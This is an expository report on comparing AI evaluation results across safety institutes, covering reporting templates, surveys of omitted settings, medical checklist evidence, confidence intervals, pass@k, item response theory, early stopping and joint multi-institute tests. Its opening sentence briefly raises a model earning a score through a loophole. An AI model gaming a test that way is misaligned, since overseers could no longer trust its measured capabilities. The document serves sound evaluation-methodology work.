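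Software can search machine-readable reports for every result with the same temperature and token limit in seconds, which nobody could do by reading. It can't determine whether a scaffold was any good, or whether the model earned its score through a loophole. A report written for people can explain those things, but readers can't compare two institutes' elicitation if both just write "we made extensive efforts at elicitation". An institute would need both kinds of report, and even perfect reports would only show how two tests differed. Readers still couldn't work out what Institute B would have scored with Institute A's tools.

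Governments already have much of the machine-readable part. Ghosh and colleagues list Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, among the tools that log each run's prompts, model answers, scores and configuration. Every Eval Ever has a converter for Inspect logs. An institute that uses Inspect should have most of the settings for each run on file, and would mainly have to decide which to release. Someone would still have to write down what happened outside the software, such as how many weeks the team spent on elicitation, which safeguards the developer had switched off, and whether specialists agreed with the grader. Ghosh and colleagues mention continuing contact with UK AISI and CAISI, but don't report that either has adopted the format.

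### Which facts reports leave out

Three surveys have measured how complete published reports are. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) graded three companies' reports against STREAM. Ghosh and colleagues used their software to analyze a large collection of public results, and Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on whether they included the background information listed on an audit card.

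| Survey | What it covered | Facts most often missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reed and colleagues | Reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, spring 2025 | Sample questions, full details of elicitation, and the results that would have changed the conclusion: absent from all three |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks | For agents, the evaluation plan and limits (missing from 100%); for all tests, the token limit (95.6%) and temperature (93.9%) |
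| Staufer and colleagues | 20 reports by developers, institutes and others, 2023 to 2025 | How evaluators were chosen and paid (average 0.15 out of 2); access and resources (0.35 out of 2) |

Reed and colleagues chose companies that already published more than most. Two graders assessed the reporting on most of the tests separately, but for lack of time only one made the first assessment of Google's report. All three graders then settled the final grades together, and the companies were sent the findings for comment before the work was finished. Of the 23 criteria in the tally, 16 were met in part or in full by at least one report, and seven were met by none. The counts for individual tests were much lower. For any one test, Google's report met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23.

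The companies also left out different information. Google gave labelled confidence intervals for a virology test but no human scores for comparison. OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores for versions of the same test but no labelled intervals. When the researchers added specialists' scores from other papers to Google's results, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the specialists on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. Google's chart compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers would have seen some progress but not its extent.

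OpenAI's results on the virology test show how much an answer format can matter. OpenAI used a version with one correct choice per question, and o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1. SecureBio, which built the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must pick out every correct choice. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI did state the format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI's report.

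All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, so they graded companies against their own idea of a good report. The companies had also published their reports before STREAM existed. The study shows what three well-documented reports lacked in spring 2025, and Reed and colleagues think reporting has become more detailed over time.

The Evaluation Cards survey is far larger and found worse reporting. Ghosh and colleagues grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric path, and 96.5% of these lacked at least one of the few settings needed to repeat the test. The typical benchmark had only 10.7% of its documentation fields filled in. In 180 cases where both a developer and an outside evaluator reported on the same model and benchmark, the outside evaluators supplied an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, while the developers supplied none.

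These percentages probably exaggerate the problem. The software collects data from leaderboards and shared collections, and a developer may have reported the temperature only in a PDF. That information is effectively unavailable to someone comparing thousands of models, but its absence from the data doesn't mean that 96.5% of evaluators kept their settings secret.

The survey also found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a result from only one party, so few scores could be compared. Where several organizations had reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups. Some of those gaps may be due to chance, because the software applies the same threshold to a test with 50 questions as to one with 5,000. The rest could come from unreported differences in set-up.

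Both surveys mostly cover developers and leaderboards, though the audit card survey also includes three reports by government institutes, all from 2024. An early UK AISI report averaged 0.67 out of 2, below the overall average of 0.86. Two joint reports by the British and American institutes, on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, each averaged 1.22 on the nine scores listed for them (the paper prints 1.25). That put them among the five best of the 20. DeepSeek's report on its R1 model scored 0.22.

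All three institute reports scored zero for integrity, which covers how the evaluators were chosen and paid and what conflicts of interest they had. This fits the official guidance, in which only Canada's list includes conflicts of interest. Three reports from 2024 are weak evidence about the institutes' current work, and nobody seems to have published a similar survey of the institutes' later reports or graded those reports against STREAM.

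### What checklists achieved in medicine

All these proposals are based on the assumption that a template improves reports. Medical researchers have tested that assumption for decades. In 1996 a group of researchers and journal editors published CONSORT, a checklist for reporting randomized trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance. Hundreds of medical journals have endorsed it.

Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, reviewed 50 studies covering 16,604 trials. They compared journals that endorsed the CONSORT checklist with journals that did not, using 27 measures of complete reporting. The endorsing journals did better on 25 measures, but only five of the differences were statistically significant at the strict level the reviewers chose.

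Some of those five were large. Trials in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to describe allocation concealment properly (99% confidence interval 25% to 161%). Allocation concealment means keeping the next patient's treatment secret from the staff who enroll patients, so that they can't steer sicker people towards one group. Trials in endorsing journals were also about 60% more likely to explain how the researchers chose the number of patients. There was no difference in descriptions of the treatment itself.

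None of the 50 studies was a randomized experiment, so the endorsing journals may simply have had better editors. Three of the reviewers also led the CONSORT group. But "endorsement" often meant only a line in the instructions to authors, and a stricter policy might have done more. Reporting remained poor overall even in the endorsing journals, and the *CONSORT 2025 statement*, the latest version of the checklist, still describes reports of trials as inadequate.

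Later experiments tested what journals could do beyond endorsing a checklist. In *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023), journals emailed some peer reviewers a list of the ten most important and most neglected items. In 243 published trials, authors properly reported 69.3% of the items when reviewers had received the email and 66.6% when they had not, a difference that chance could easily explain. A parallel experiment with 178 published trial plans found almost no difference.

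Expert checking worked better. In *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned half of 24 manuscripts at one journal to an extra check. A researcher who knew CONSORT well checked eight core items in each and, through the editor, sent the authors precise requests for whatever was missing. Those manuscripts ended up properly reporting an average of 7.0 items, against 5.7 for the others. The check took an average of 87 minutes per manuscript. The experiment was small, and six of the 24 scores were estimates because the journal had rejected the papers, so the true benefit could be much smaller or larger.

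Developers and institutes publish their own AI evaluation reports, with no equivalent of a journal editor to stop them from leaving fields blank. An institute could still ask an outside expert, or a colleague at another institute, to check a draft before publication. Checking 28 criteria at the pace of Blanco's checker would take about five hours, far less than the weeks a team may spend on elicitation.

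### Box-ticking, gaming and rigid forms

The same experiment shows that a completed checklist does not guarantee a complete report. All 24 manuscripts came with a completed CONSORT checklist, as the journal required, yet before peer review they properly reported fewer than five of the eight items on average.

Research on animals has produced similar results. In *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, a journal requested a completed checklist for animal studies with about half of 1,689 manuscripts. No manuscript in either group met every requirement, which was a hard target because the assessors checked 108 items. Only the description of how the animals were kept improved, from 52.1% to 74.1%. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* found contradictions between checklists and the papers they accompanied, though only three of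 the papers it examined included a checklist. It also cites evidence that reporting improved at a group of *Nature* journals that made a checklist compulsory.

Dhar and colleagues expect companies to exploit such forms. They use the term "compliance washing" for satisfying a rule by disclosing something, however partial or flattering. Template designers have tried to prevent this in different ways. McCaslin and colleagues removed vague questions that almost any answer would satisfy. They ask about the question writers' experience and whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, rather than whether a report describes how the developers built the test. Ghosh and colleagues give no grades and publish no rankings, so companies have no overall score to maximize.

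STREAM's grades for individual criteria are more useful than the total score. A report earns as much credit for stating how long the team had to study the results, which takes one sentence, as for fully describing its elicitation. An institute could therefore get a respectable total by meeting the easier criteria while omitting the facts that readers most need for a comparison.

Template fields that require specifics also make false or empty answers riskier. "We tested the model thoroughly" is too vague to disprove, but anyone with access to the logs can check a claim like "Ten attempts per task, with 10 million tokens each." Few outsiders have that access, however, and Staufer and colleagues concede that a card alone can't prove that its contents are true. Other disciplines have the same problem and rely on formal scrutiny and occasional lawsuits.

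Members of the Network were more worried that a fixed format would not suit the variety of tests that institutes run. The researchers' templates mostly avoid this problem because they specify what evaluators disclose, not which tests they run. Dhar and colleagues make this point in reply to critics who think a standard format is premature while the science is changing. STREAM has separate criteria for human and automated graders, and gives full credit to an evaluator who ran no tests under other conditions but explains why. An institute with an unusual test would have to explain more, but would not have to change the test.

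A fixed list can still miss what matters about a particular test. McCaslin and colleagues say that their criteria are not sufficient for uplift studies, whose readers also need to know how the researchers recruited and trained participants. Lists also go out of date. Temperature and answer length are worth recording when a model answers exam questions, but the total token budget and the tools usually matter more for an agent that works for hours. Evaluation Cards already have extra fields for agents, and McCaslin and colleagues call their standard "version 1" because they expect to revise it. An institute that adopted a template would therefore need to state which version it used, as it should for the test itself.

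## What the uncertainty around a score means

Two institutes can report the same score with very different 95% confidence intervals without either making a mistake. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions, and evaluators can repeat a test in more than one way.

### Repeating the same tasks or drawing new ones

On the hacking test, the model always solves 30 of the 100 tasks, solves another 30 half the time and never solves the remaining 40, so it averages 45%. The earlier figures of about 3 points of movement on the same 100 tasks and about 5 on new ones come from these chances.

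If the tasks stay the same, the score changes only because the model succeeds on some attempts at a task and fails on others. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, measures this spread. If a model solves 30 of 100 tasks half the time and gets the same result on every attempt at the other 70, the variance between attempts is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for each of the 30 tasks and zero for each of the 70. The average over all 100 tasks is 0.075.

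If the tasks are new, their difficulty can change too. The model's chances of success on the present tasks are 1, 0.5 or 0, and the variance of those chances around 0.45 is 0.1725. The two parts add up:

total variance = variance between tasks + average variance between attempts at the same task

0.2475 = 0.1725 + 0.075

Dividing a variance by the number of tasks and taking the square root gives the standard error, which is roughly how far a score typically falls from the true value. Here it is 2.7 points for the same tasks and 5.0 points for new ones. A 95% interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction.

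| | Interval for these 100 tasks | Interval for tasks like these |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt per task | 40% to 50% | 35% to 55% |
| Ten attempts per task | 43% to 47% | 37% to 53% |

Extra attempts shrink the left-hand interval towards zero width but barely narrow the right-hand one, because the institute still has only 100 tasks. An institute that runs many attempts and reports the left-hand interval will therefore look far more certain than one that reports the right-hand interval from the same data.

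The narrow interval is sometimes the right one. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving test with public questions, where all that matters is whether people know those answers. Similarly, an institute that says "the model completed this simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts" is making a claim about one task. But if it says the model is good at hacking, it is treating its tasks as a sample and needs the wide interval. Wang criticizes Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, for intervals that count only the variation between attempts.

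When a model attempts each task several times, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends averaging the attempts at each task first, then calculating the standard error from those averages. Miller warns against treating every attempt as an independent observation. With ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, that would mean 1,000 observations and an interval of 42% to 48%, which is too narrow for estimating performance on new tasks and too wide for performance on the present ones.

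### The standard error of a percentage

If a model makes one attempt at each of *n* unrelated items and solves a share *p* of them, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

This formula covers both sources of variation, so it gives the wide interval. It assumes the items are independent, but often they are not. A reading test may ask ten questions about one passage, and a hacking test may plant five flaws in one simulated system. A model that misunderstands the passage or can't get into the system will fail the related items together.

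Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error:

clustered SE = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different items in the same group, s̄ is the average score on the whole test, and the sum runs over every such pair, counted in both orders. If a model tends to pass or fail related items together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. If its results on related items are independent, the products roughly cancel out and the correction is close to zero.

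The correction can be large. When Miller applied it to results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP, a reading test, tripled from 0.44 to 1.34 points. It nearly doubled on MGSM, which has the same mathematics questions in several languages. Suppose the 100 hacking tasks were really 20 systems with five tasks each, and the model always solved all five or none. Institute A would then have 20 independent observations, and the standard error of its 60% score would be 11 points instead of the 4.9 given by the simple formula. Readers need to know the number of groups to make this correction, so Miller suggests printing it next to the number of questions.

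### Small tests and perfect scores

The Canadian institute's example of 83 correct answers out of 100 shows that even the choice of formula matters a little. The standard error is √(0.83 × 0.17/100), or 3.8 points, so the usual calculation gives 76% to 90%. ISED's post gives 74% to 89%. Those figures match a method called the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

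The Wilson interval shifts the range towards 50% and never goes below 0% or above 100%. For a score of 83 out of 100, the shift is only a point or two, but it matters much more on small tests.

The usual method for calculating a 95% interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which holds well only for large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated thousands of tests with known success rates. With 100 items, the usual "95%" intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and with fewer items they did so less often. The clustered correction did not fix this problem for small tests. The paper recommends the Wilson interval for simple cases, or a Bayesian interval, which combines the data with explicit starting assumptions.

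The usual formula fails for a perfect score, because when *p* is 1, p(1 − p) is zero and so is the standard error. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which compares a Chinese open-weight model with several others, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at "100.0 ± 0.0" on a set of 30 mathematics problems. GPT-5.5 may well have solved all 30 every time, but that doesn't prove it would solve every problem of the same kind. The Wilson interval for 30 out of 30 is 89% to 100%.

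Strictly, the interval around a score is a range for the model's underlying success rate. ISED's post describes it, slightly inaccurately, as the range of scores to expect if someone repeated the evaluation with similar questions. The score on a second test would also vary by chance, and it would fall outside the first test's interval about one time in six. An institute that repeats another institute's test and gets a score just outside the published range therefore hasn't necessarily found an error.

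### Comparing 83 with 87

In the Canadian example, a second model answers 87 of the 100 questions correctly. If each model had answered its own random set of 100 questions, the standard error of the difference would be

√(3.8² + 3.4²) ≈ 5.0 points

The second model is therefore ahead by 4 points, give or take 9.9. The range runs from 6 points behind to 14 points ahead, so the test doesn't show which model is better.

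ISED reaches the same conclusion by noting that the two models' intervals overlap. That works here but isn't reliable in general. Suppose each model answered 1,000 questions and the percentages stayed the same. The intervals would be 80.5% to 85.2% and 84.8% to 88.9%, which still overlap slightly, but the difference would be 4 points, give or take 3.1, which excludes zero. Checking for overlap adds the two margins of error in full, whereas the square root in the formula accounts for independent errors partly canceling.

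The comparison changes again if both models answered the same questions, because only the questions that one got right and the other got wrong help show which model is better. If the models were equally able, each of these disagreements would be as likely to favor one as the other, like a coin toss. The table shows how often coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed, in either direction. The disagreement counts are invented but consistent with the scores.

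| Scores out of 100 | Solved only by the higher-scoring model | Solved only by the lower-scoring model | Chance of so uneven a split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 and 87 | 4 | 0 | 12.5% |
| 83 and 87 | 10 | 6 | 45% |
| 83 and 91 | 9 | 1 | 2% |
| 83 and 91 | 16 | 8 | 15% |

With one attempt per question, scores of 83 and 87 can't establish which model is better. Even in the most favorable case, where the models disagreed on only four questions and the higher scorer was right on all four, chance alone would produce a split that one-sided one time in eight. With 83 and 91, the strength of the evidence depends on how many questions the models disagreed on, which the two totals don't show. The separate intervals overlap (74% to 89% and 84% to 95%), and treating the scores as independent samples gives a difference of 8 points, give or take 9.3. But if the models disagreed on ten questions and the higher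 scorer was right on nine of them, the evidence that it is better is fairly strong. If they disagreed on 24 and it was right on 16, the evidence is weak.

This is the best statistical argument for publishing the result for each item, which NIST's draft only asks evaluators to consider. The file needs only an identifier for each item and a pass or fail for each attempt, and it can leave out the questions. If an institute won't release even that, it could publish the paired difference for the models it tested itself, as Miller suggests, along with the correlation between their item scores. That would help readers compare models within one report, but not compare a model in Institute A's report with a different model in Institute B's.

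Pairing works because the same questions tend to be hard for different models, and it works better with repeated attempts. Wang gives figures for models that solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems. If evaluators treat the scores as independent and make one attempt per problem, two such models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing the problems and averaging over many attempts reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. Wang found a similar pattern on most of the benchmarks studied, but all of them graded answers as right or wrong, so the pattern might not hold for essays or research plans.

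Evaluators can also calculate in advance the smallest difference their test could detect. Under assumptions that Miller considers reasonable, a test with 198 questions and one attempt at each would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 13.2 points. With ten attempts at each question, the detectable gap falls to 7.5 points. For a test with 100 questions, the same formula gives about 19 points with one attempt and 11 with ten. To detect a gap of 3 points, evaluators would need roughly 1,000 questions even if they removed all variation between attempts. Few institutes will ever have 1,000 hacking tasks, so institutes should expect many of their comparisons between leading models to be inconclusive.

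If two institutes used different token budgets or other settings, pairing the items would make the gap clearer without explaining it.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026) distinguishes two quantities that evaluators tend to confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of items in a benchmark, while generalized accuracy is its performance on all the potential items similar to those. In the hacking example, both are estimated at 45%, but the narrow interval applies to benchmark accuracy and the wide one to generalized accuracy.

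They then try to estimate generalized accuracy more precisely without adding items, using a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM). This is a form of regression that is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. A simple version looks like this:

log(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = aᵢ + bⱼ, where bⱼ ~ Normal(0, σ²)

- **pᵢⱼ** is the chance that AI model *i* solves item *j* on one attempt.
- **pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)** is the odds of success. A chance of 75% means odds of 3 to 1. Taking the logarithm puts the odds on a scale with no upper or lower limit, so the terms on the right can simply add up.
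- **aᵢ** is the ability of AI model *i*. It is a "fixed effect", which means that each AI model gets its own number.
- **bⱼ** is how easy item *j* is compared with the average item. It is a "random effect", which means that the analysis treats the items as draws from a larger population.
- **σ** is the spread of that population. The larger it is, the more the items differ in difficulty. The equation assumes that easiness follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.

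To get generalized accuracy, evaluators average the chance of success over the bell curve of item difficulties. Suppose an AI model's ability is 1 and σ is 2. It has a 73% chance of solving an average item, but its average over all items is only about 65%, because its chance of success falls more on hard items than it rises on easy ones. This method can be more precise than simple averaging because it pools information. If 20 other AI models all failed an item, the item is probably hard, so evaluators learn little about the next model if it fails too.

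Keller and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on the results of 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. GPQA-Diamond has difficult science questions, BIG-Bench Hard has many kinds of reasoning tasks, and Global-MMLU Lite tests knowledge in several languages. On GPQA-Diamond, the GLMM gave about the same scores as ordinary averaging but had the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy. Averaging over several attempts per item gave the next narrowest, and the simple formula gave the widest. For benchmark accuracy, the simple formula's intervals were wider than necessary because it allowed for variation in the questions, which are fixed. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so an institute could correctly report that one model beat another on a test without having good evidence that it would do so on a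 new set of questions.

The analysis also found that chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were harder for the 22 models than physics or biology questions, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. In BIG-Bench Hard, the models averaged about 83% on both word problems about tables and a task about logical fallacies. Their results on the table problems varied less between attempts at the same problem but more from one problem to another. More attempts per question would therefore improve the precision of the fallacy score more than that of the table score, while adding questions would help the table score more.

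Some of this precision may come from the assumptions, and if those are wrong, the intervals may be too narrow. The difficulty of real items may not follow a bell curve. One AI model may also do well on items that the others tend to get wrong, which the simple equation above does not allow for. NIST accepts that a GLMM relies on more assumptions than an average does, and reports the gain in precision only for cases where the statistical model is well specified. It argues that evaluators can check some of the assumptions against the data, and that ordinary methods also have assumptions, which evaluators often leave unstated. It wants evaluators to choose a statistical model openly and disclose its assumptions.

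This answer is convincing for public benchmarks with hundreds of questions and results from many AI models. It is much less convincing for an institute that has tested four models on 30 handmade hacking tasks, because so little data would rarely reveal a bad assumption. Checking the scores also cannot establish that the 30 tasks represent hacking in general, which depends on how people chose them.

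Evaluators could extend the same approach beyond the items to other settings, such as the scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) adds terms for the scaffold and for how well each scaffold suits each AI model, and fits them to 29,923 results from 54 AI models and 13 scaffolds. The institutes have nothing comparable for their own agent tests. To build it, they would have to pool their results for each item in a common format.

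### CAISI's combined scale

CAISI uses a close relative of this equation to combine several benchmarks into one number. The technique, item response theory, comes from school and psychological testing, where it estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. In CAISI's version,

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

where θᵢ is the ability of AI model *i* and δⱼ is the difficulty of item *j*. If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. Because the items have difficulties of their own, CAISI can place an AI model on the scale even if it hasn't attempted every item.

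CAISI stretches this scale so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold change in the odds of solving a task. A 100-point lead therefore multiplies the odds by 10^(100/400), or about 1.78. What that means in practice depends on the starting point:

| Weaker model's chance | Weaker model's odds | Odds × 1.78 | Stronger model's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.20 | 16% |
| 50% | 1 | 1.78 | 64% |
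| 90% | 9 | 16 | 94% |

CAISI (2026) evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 ± 28 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini at 749 ± 46, with 95% intervals. The 51-point gap would raise a 50% chance of success to about 57%. If the two errors are independent, the gap has a margin of error of about 54 points, so it could be due to chance. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points, and its 460-point lead over DeepSeek would raise a 50% chance of success to 93%.

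A "±" in a CAISI publication can mean either a standard error or a 95% interval. The results table in CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 doesn't label it. GLM-5.2 scored 39.3 ± 2.9 on 285 hacking challenges, and the formula for a percentage gives a standard error of 2.9 points, so the "±" appears to be a standard error. The 95% interval would be about twice as wide, from 34% to 45%. CAISI labels its charts, but some show standard errors and others show 95% intervals. Someone who copied both kinds of "±" into one spreadsheet and read them all as 95% intervals would understate the uncertainty of some scores by a factor of two.

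The scale also has no fixed zero. It depends on which AI models and benchmarks go into the calculation, and on their weights. For the DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI gave equal weight to five subject areas, and to each benchmark within an area. Dropping mathematics would have changed every score. Epoch AI, a research organization, publishes a similar index on which it set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 only to put the values in a convenient range. A 20-point lead on that index can't be compared with a 20-point lead on CAISI's scale, and the same would be true of scales that two institutes built separately.

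A single ability number can also obscure differences between kinds of task. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was far ahead of GPT-5.5 at developing software exploits (57.2 to 40.7) but no better on the hacking challenges (65.6 to 70.5). CAISI's equation cannot represent this pattern because it gives the stronger AI model the better chance on every item. CAISI chose the equation because it was simple and predicted results well, and it also publishes the separate scores.

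CAISI fitted its overall scale to 35 AI models, far fewer than the thousands of students who take a school exam. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 combinations of conditions based on six benchmarks. Some standard estimation methods became impractical on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings and item difficulties when there were few AI models or when their abilities did not follow a bell curve. These results are a good reason to publish the item scores behind CAISI's scale, although they don't show that the scale, which uses the simplest equation of its kind, is unreliable. CAISI also used the scale to estimate DeepSeek's score of 32% on the hacking challenges from a subset of them. It marked the figure as an estimate, and any institute that does the same should mark its figures too.

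### Why pass@k is not an average

If a model has a chance *p* of solving an item on a single attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The score for the whole test is the average of this value over the items. It measures what a persistent attacker could do only if the attacker can tell when an attempt has worked. An average over attempts is the better measure for someone who gets one try or can't recognize a wrong answer.

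No formula converts between a model's average success rate and its pass@10, because the result depends on how the successes are spread over the tasks. Three models could all average 45% on the hacking test and have different pass@10 scores. A model that always solves the same 45 tasks would score 45%, the model from the earlier example scores 60%, and a model with a 45% chance on every task would score 99.7%. An institute that compares one developer's pass@10 with another's average could easily rank a weaker model first.

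Evaluators can calculate pass@k in different ways from the same attempts. Suppose a model solves a task in 2 of 10 attempts and an institute wants pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds. Treating 20% as the model's success rate gives 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. But there are 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and 56 of those choices contain no success, which gives 1 − 56/252, or 78%. The second method is right on average, while the first tends to be too low. If an institute publishes the number of attempts and successes for each task, readers can calculate the average and pass@k for any k up to the number of attempts.

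### Tests that stop early

So far, the number of attempts has been fixed in advance. UK AISI has released optstop, a tool that works with Inspect and ends an evaluation once the score is precise enough. AISI's *Optimal stopping* presents it as a way to save money, since some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens.

As results come in, optstop calculates a credible interval for each item and for each combination of model and task. A credible interval is a range that contains the true value with a stated probability, given the data and some starting assumptions. The tool stops collecting data when the interval is narrower than a chosen width, or when new results barely narrow it. If neither happens, the evaluation runs to its planned end. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop treats the interval as five times wider than it is and so collects data for longer, because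 a safety test may be meant to detect even one rare success.

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) tested the tool in nine settings, most of them with 200 items and ten attempts at each. It would have saved between 57% and 97% of the attempts. Scores changed by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most. These savings depend on planning many attempts to begin with, so an institute that can run only three per task has fewer to cut.

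Early stopping affects what an institute has to report. In the three settings with continuous scores (such as the average of several ratings), optstop would have stopped after 54 to 142 attempts, leaving at least 58 of the test's 200 items unused. Two institutes could both say they had used the same 200-item benchmark but have scores from different parts of it, and only the items they had in common would be useful for a paired comparison. Item order also matters, because an evaluation that stops early will overstate the model's ability if the easy items come first. Inspect shuffles the items only if the evaluator turns that option on.

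Optstop's intervals are also of a different kind. Their default level is 97%, which makes them about a tenth wider than the usual 95% intervals. The tool guarantees an interval's width, but not how often intervals contain the true value. In one simulation with moderate differences between items, Pilditch found that intervals with a nominal level of 94% contained the true value only about 80% of the time. Since optstop logs each decision to stop and the reason for it, an institute that uses it already has the information it would need to publish.

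### The facts to print with a score

A reader who wants to compare scores from two institutes needs the following from each of them:

- the number of items the model attempted, how many groups of related items they form, and the number of attempts at each item
- whether the score is an average, pass@k (and for what *k*) or something else
- whether the interval allows for different items or only for repeated attempts at the same ones
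- the level of the interval and the method behind it, including any statistical model and its assumptions, and whether "±" means a standard error or an interval
- the rule for stopping, if the evaluators did not fix the number of attempts in advance, and whether they shuffled the items
- for any comparison between models, the difference with its own interval, paired if the items were the same
- for a combined scale, the benchmarks, weights and AI models that went into it, and any scores that the evaluators estimated
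- a file with the result of every attempt at every item.

Most of this fits in a sentence or two. In the hacking example, the institute could write: "The model averaged 45% over ten attempts at each of 100 unrelated tasks. The 95% confidence interval for similar tasks is 37% to 53%." The file of results takes more effort to prepare, but readers can use it to recalculate nearly everything else on the list.

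## What joint tests and controlled runs show about settings that change a score

Confidence intervals account for chance variation in a score, but not for the effect of a different prompt, a larger token budget or another grader. Evaluators can measure that effect only by retesting the same model with the setting changed. The Network's members have done some of this in three joint exercises since 2024, and UK AISI has run larger experiments of its own. Newer models have long overtaken those in the joint exercises, so the scores are only of historical interest, but the reasons they differed still matter.

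### Three institutes test one model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) presented this pilot as a proof of concept, meant mainly to see what happens when several institutes run the same test. Its members knew that the public benchmarks they had chosen were probably too easy for the model. All three institutes ran GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. Only the American institute reported results for a third benchmark, which covers fourteen languages.

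| | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, first result | 89.9% | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 96.4% ± 0.5 |
| GSM8K, after debugging | 96.2% | No change | No change |
| SQuAD2.0 (with partial credit) | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |
| Prompt for SQuAD2.0 | Basic instructions, four worked examples | Basic instructions, no examples | Detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning, no examples |

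The GSM8K gap was unintentional. All three institutes had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the US had used the same eight examples, yet their scores differed by 6.5 points. The teams exchanged code and logs and traced the gap to how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much the model could write before being cut off. Either setting can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong. Fixing the problem raised Singapore's score by 6.3 points, or about 83 of the benchmark's 1,319 problems.

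A list of the main settings would not have let readers explain the gap, because Singapore and the US could both have reported "eight worked examples, step-by-step reasoning" and attached the same examples. The institutes found the cause only because they could see each other's code and output.

On SQuAD2.0, the teams used different prompts on purpose, and the American team spent extra time improving its own. The highest and lowest of the three scores were 9.4 points apart. None of them is wrong, but the margins of error that the British and American institutes reported are tiny compared with the difference between their scores. The Network's members found it more informative to report the range of scores across several prompts. They also discussed registering the settings before a test, which would have caught some of the accidental differences.

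### Ten languages and one testing team

The next exercise tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, and members presented the first results in Paris in February 2025. Vij, Chua and colleagues later published the full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026). The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick the model. Singapore then ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages, and each institute graded the answers in the languages its staff knew.

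On average, the graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues name both models but call them "Model A" and "Model B" in the results, so readers can't tell which scored higher. They also describe both as having 20 to 30 billion parameters, although the open-weight versions of Mistral Large, one of the two, have 123 billion. Nobody could use these scores as a baseline for a later test, even with the same prompts.

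Grading was the harder problem. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the Network members' summary, lists the lack of standardized grading rubrics among the exercise's limitations. Singapore had written a detailed guide for the graders, but they still had to interpret it. One prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was meant to test whether a model would help infringe copyright. The Canadian team, which graded the Cantonese answers, pointed out that Eliot's copyright expired in Canada in 2016. In Britain it lasts until the end of 2035, so a Canadian grader and a British one could reasonably give the same answer opposite grades.

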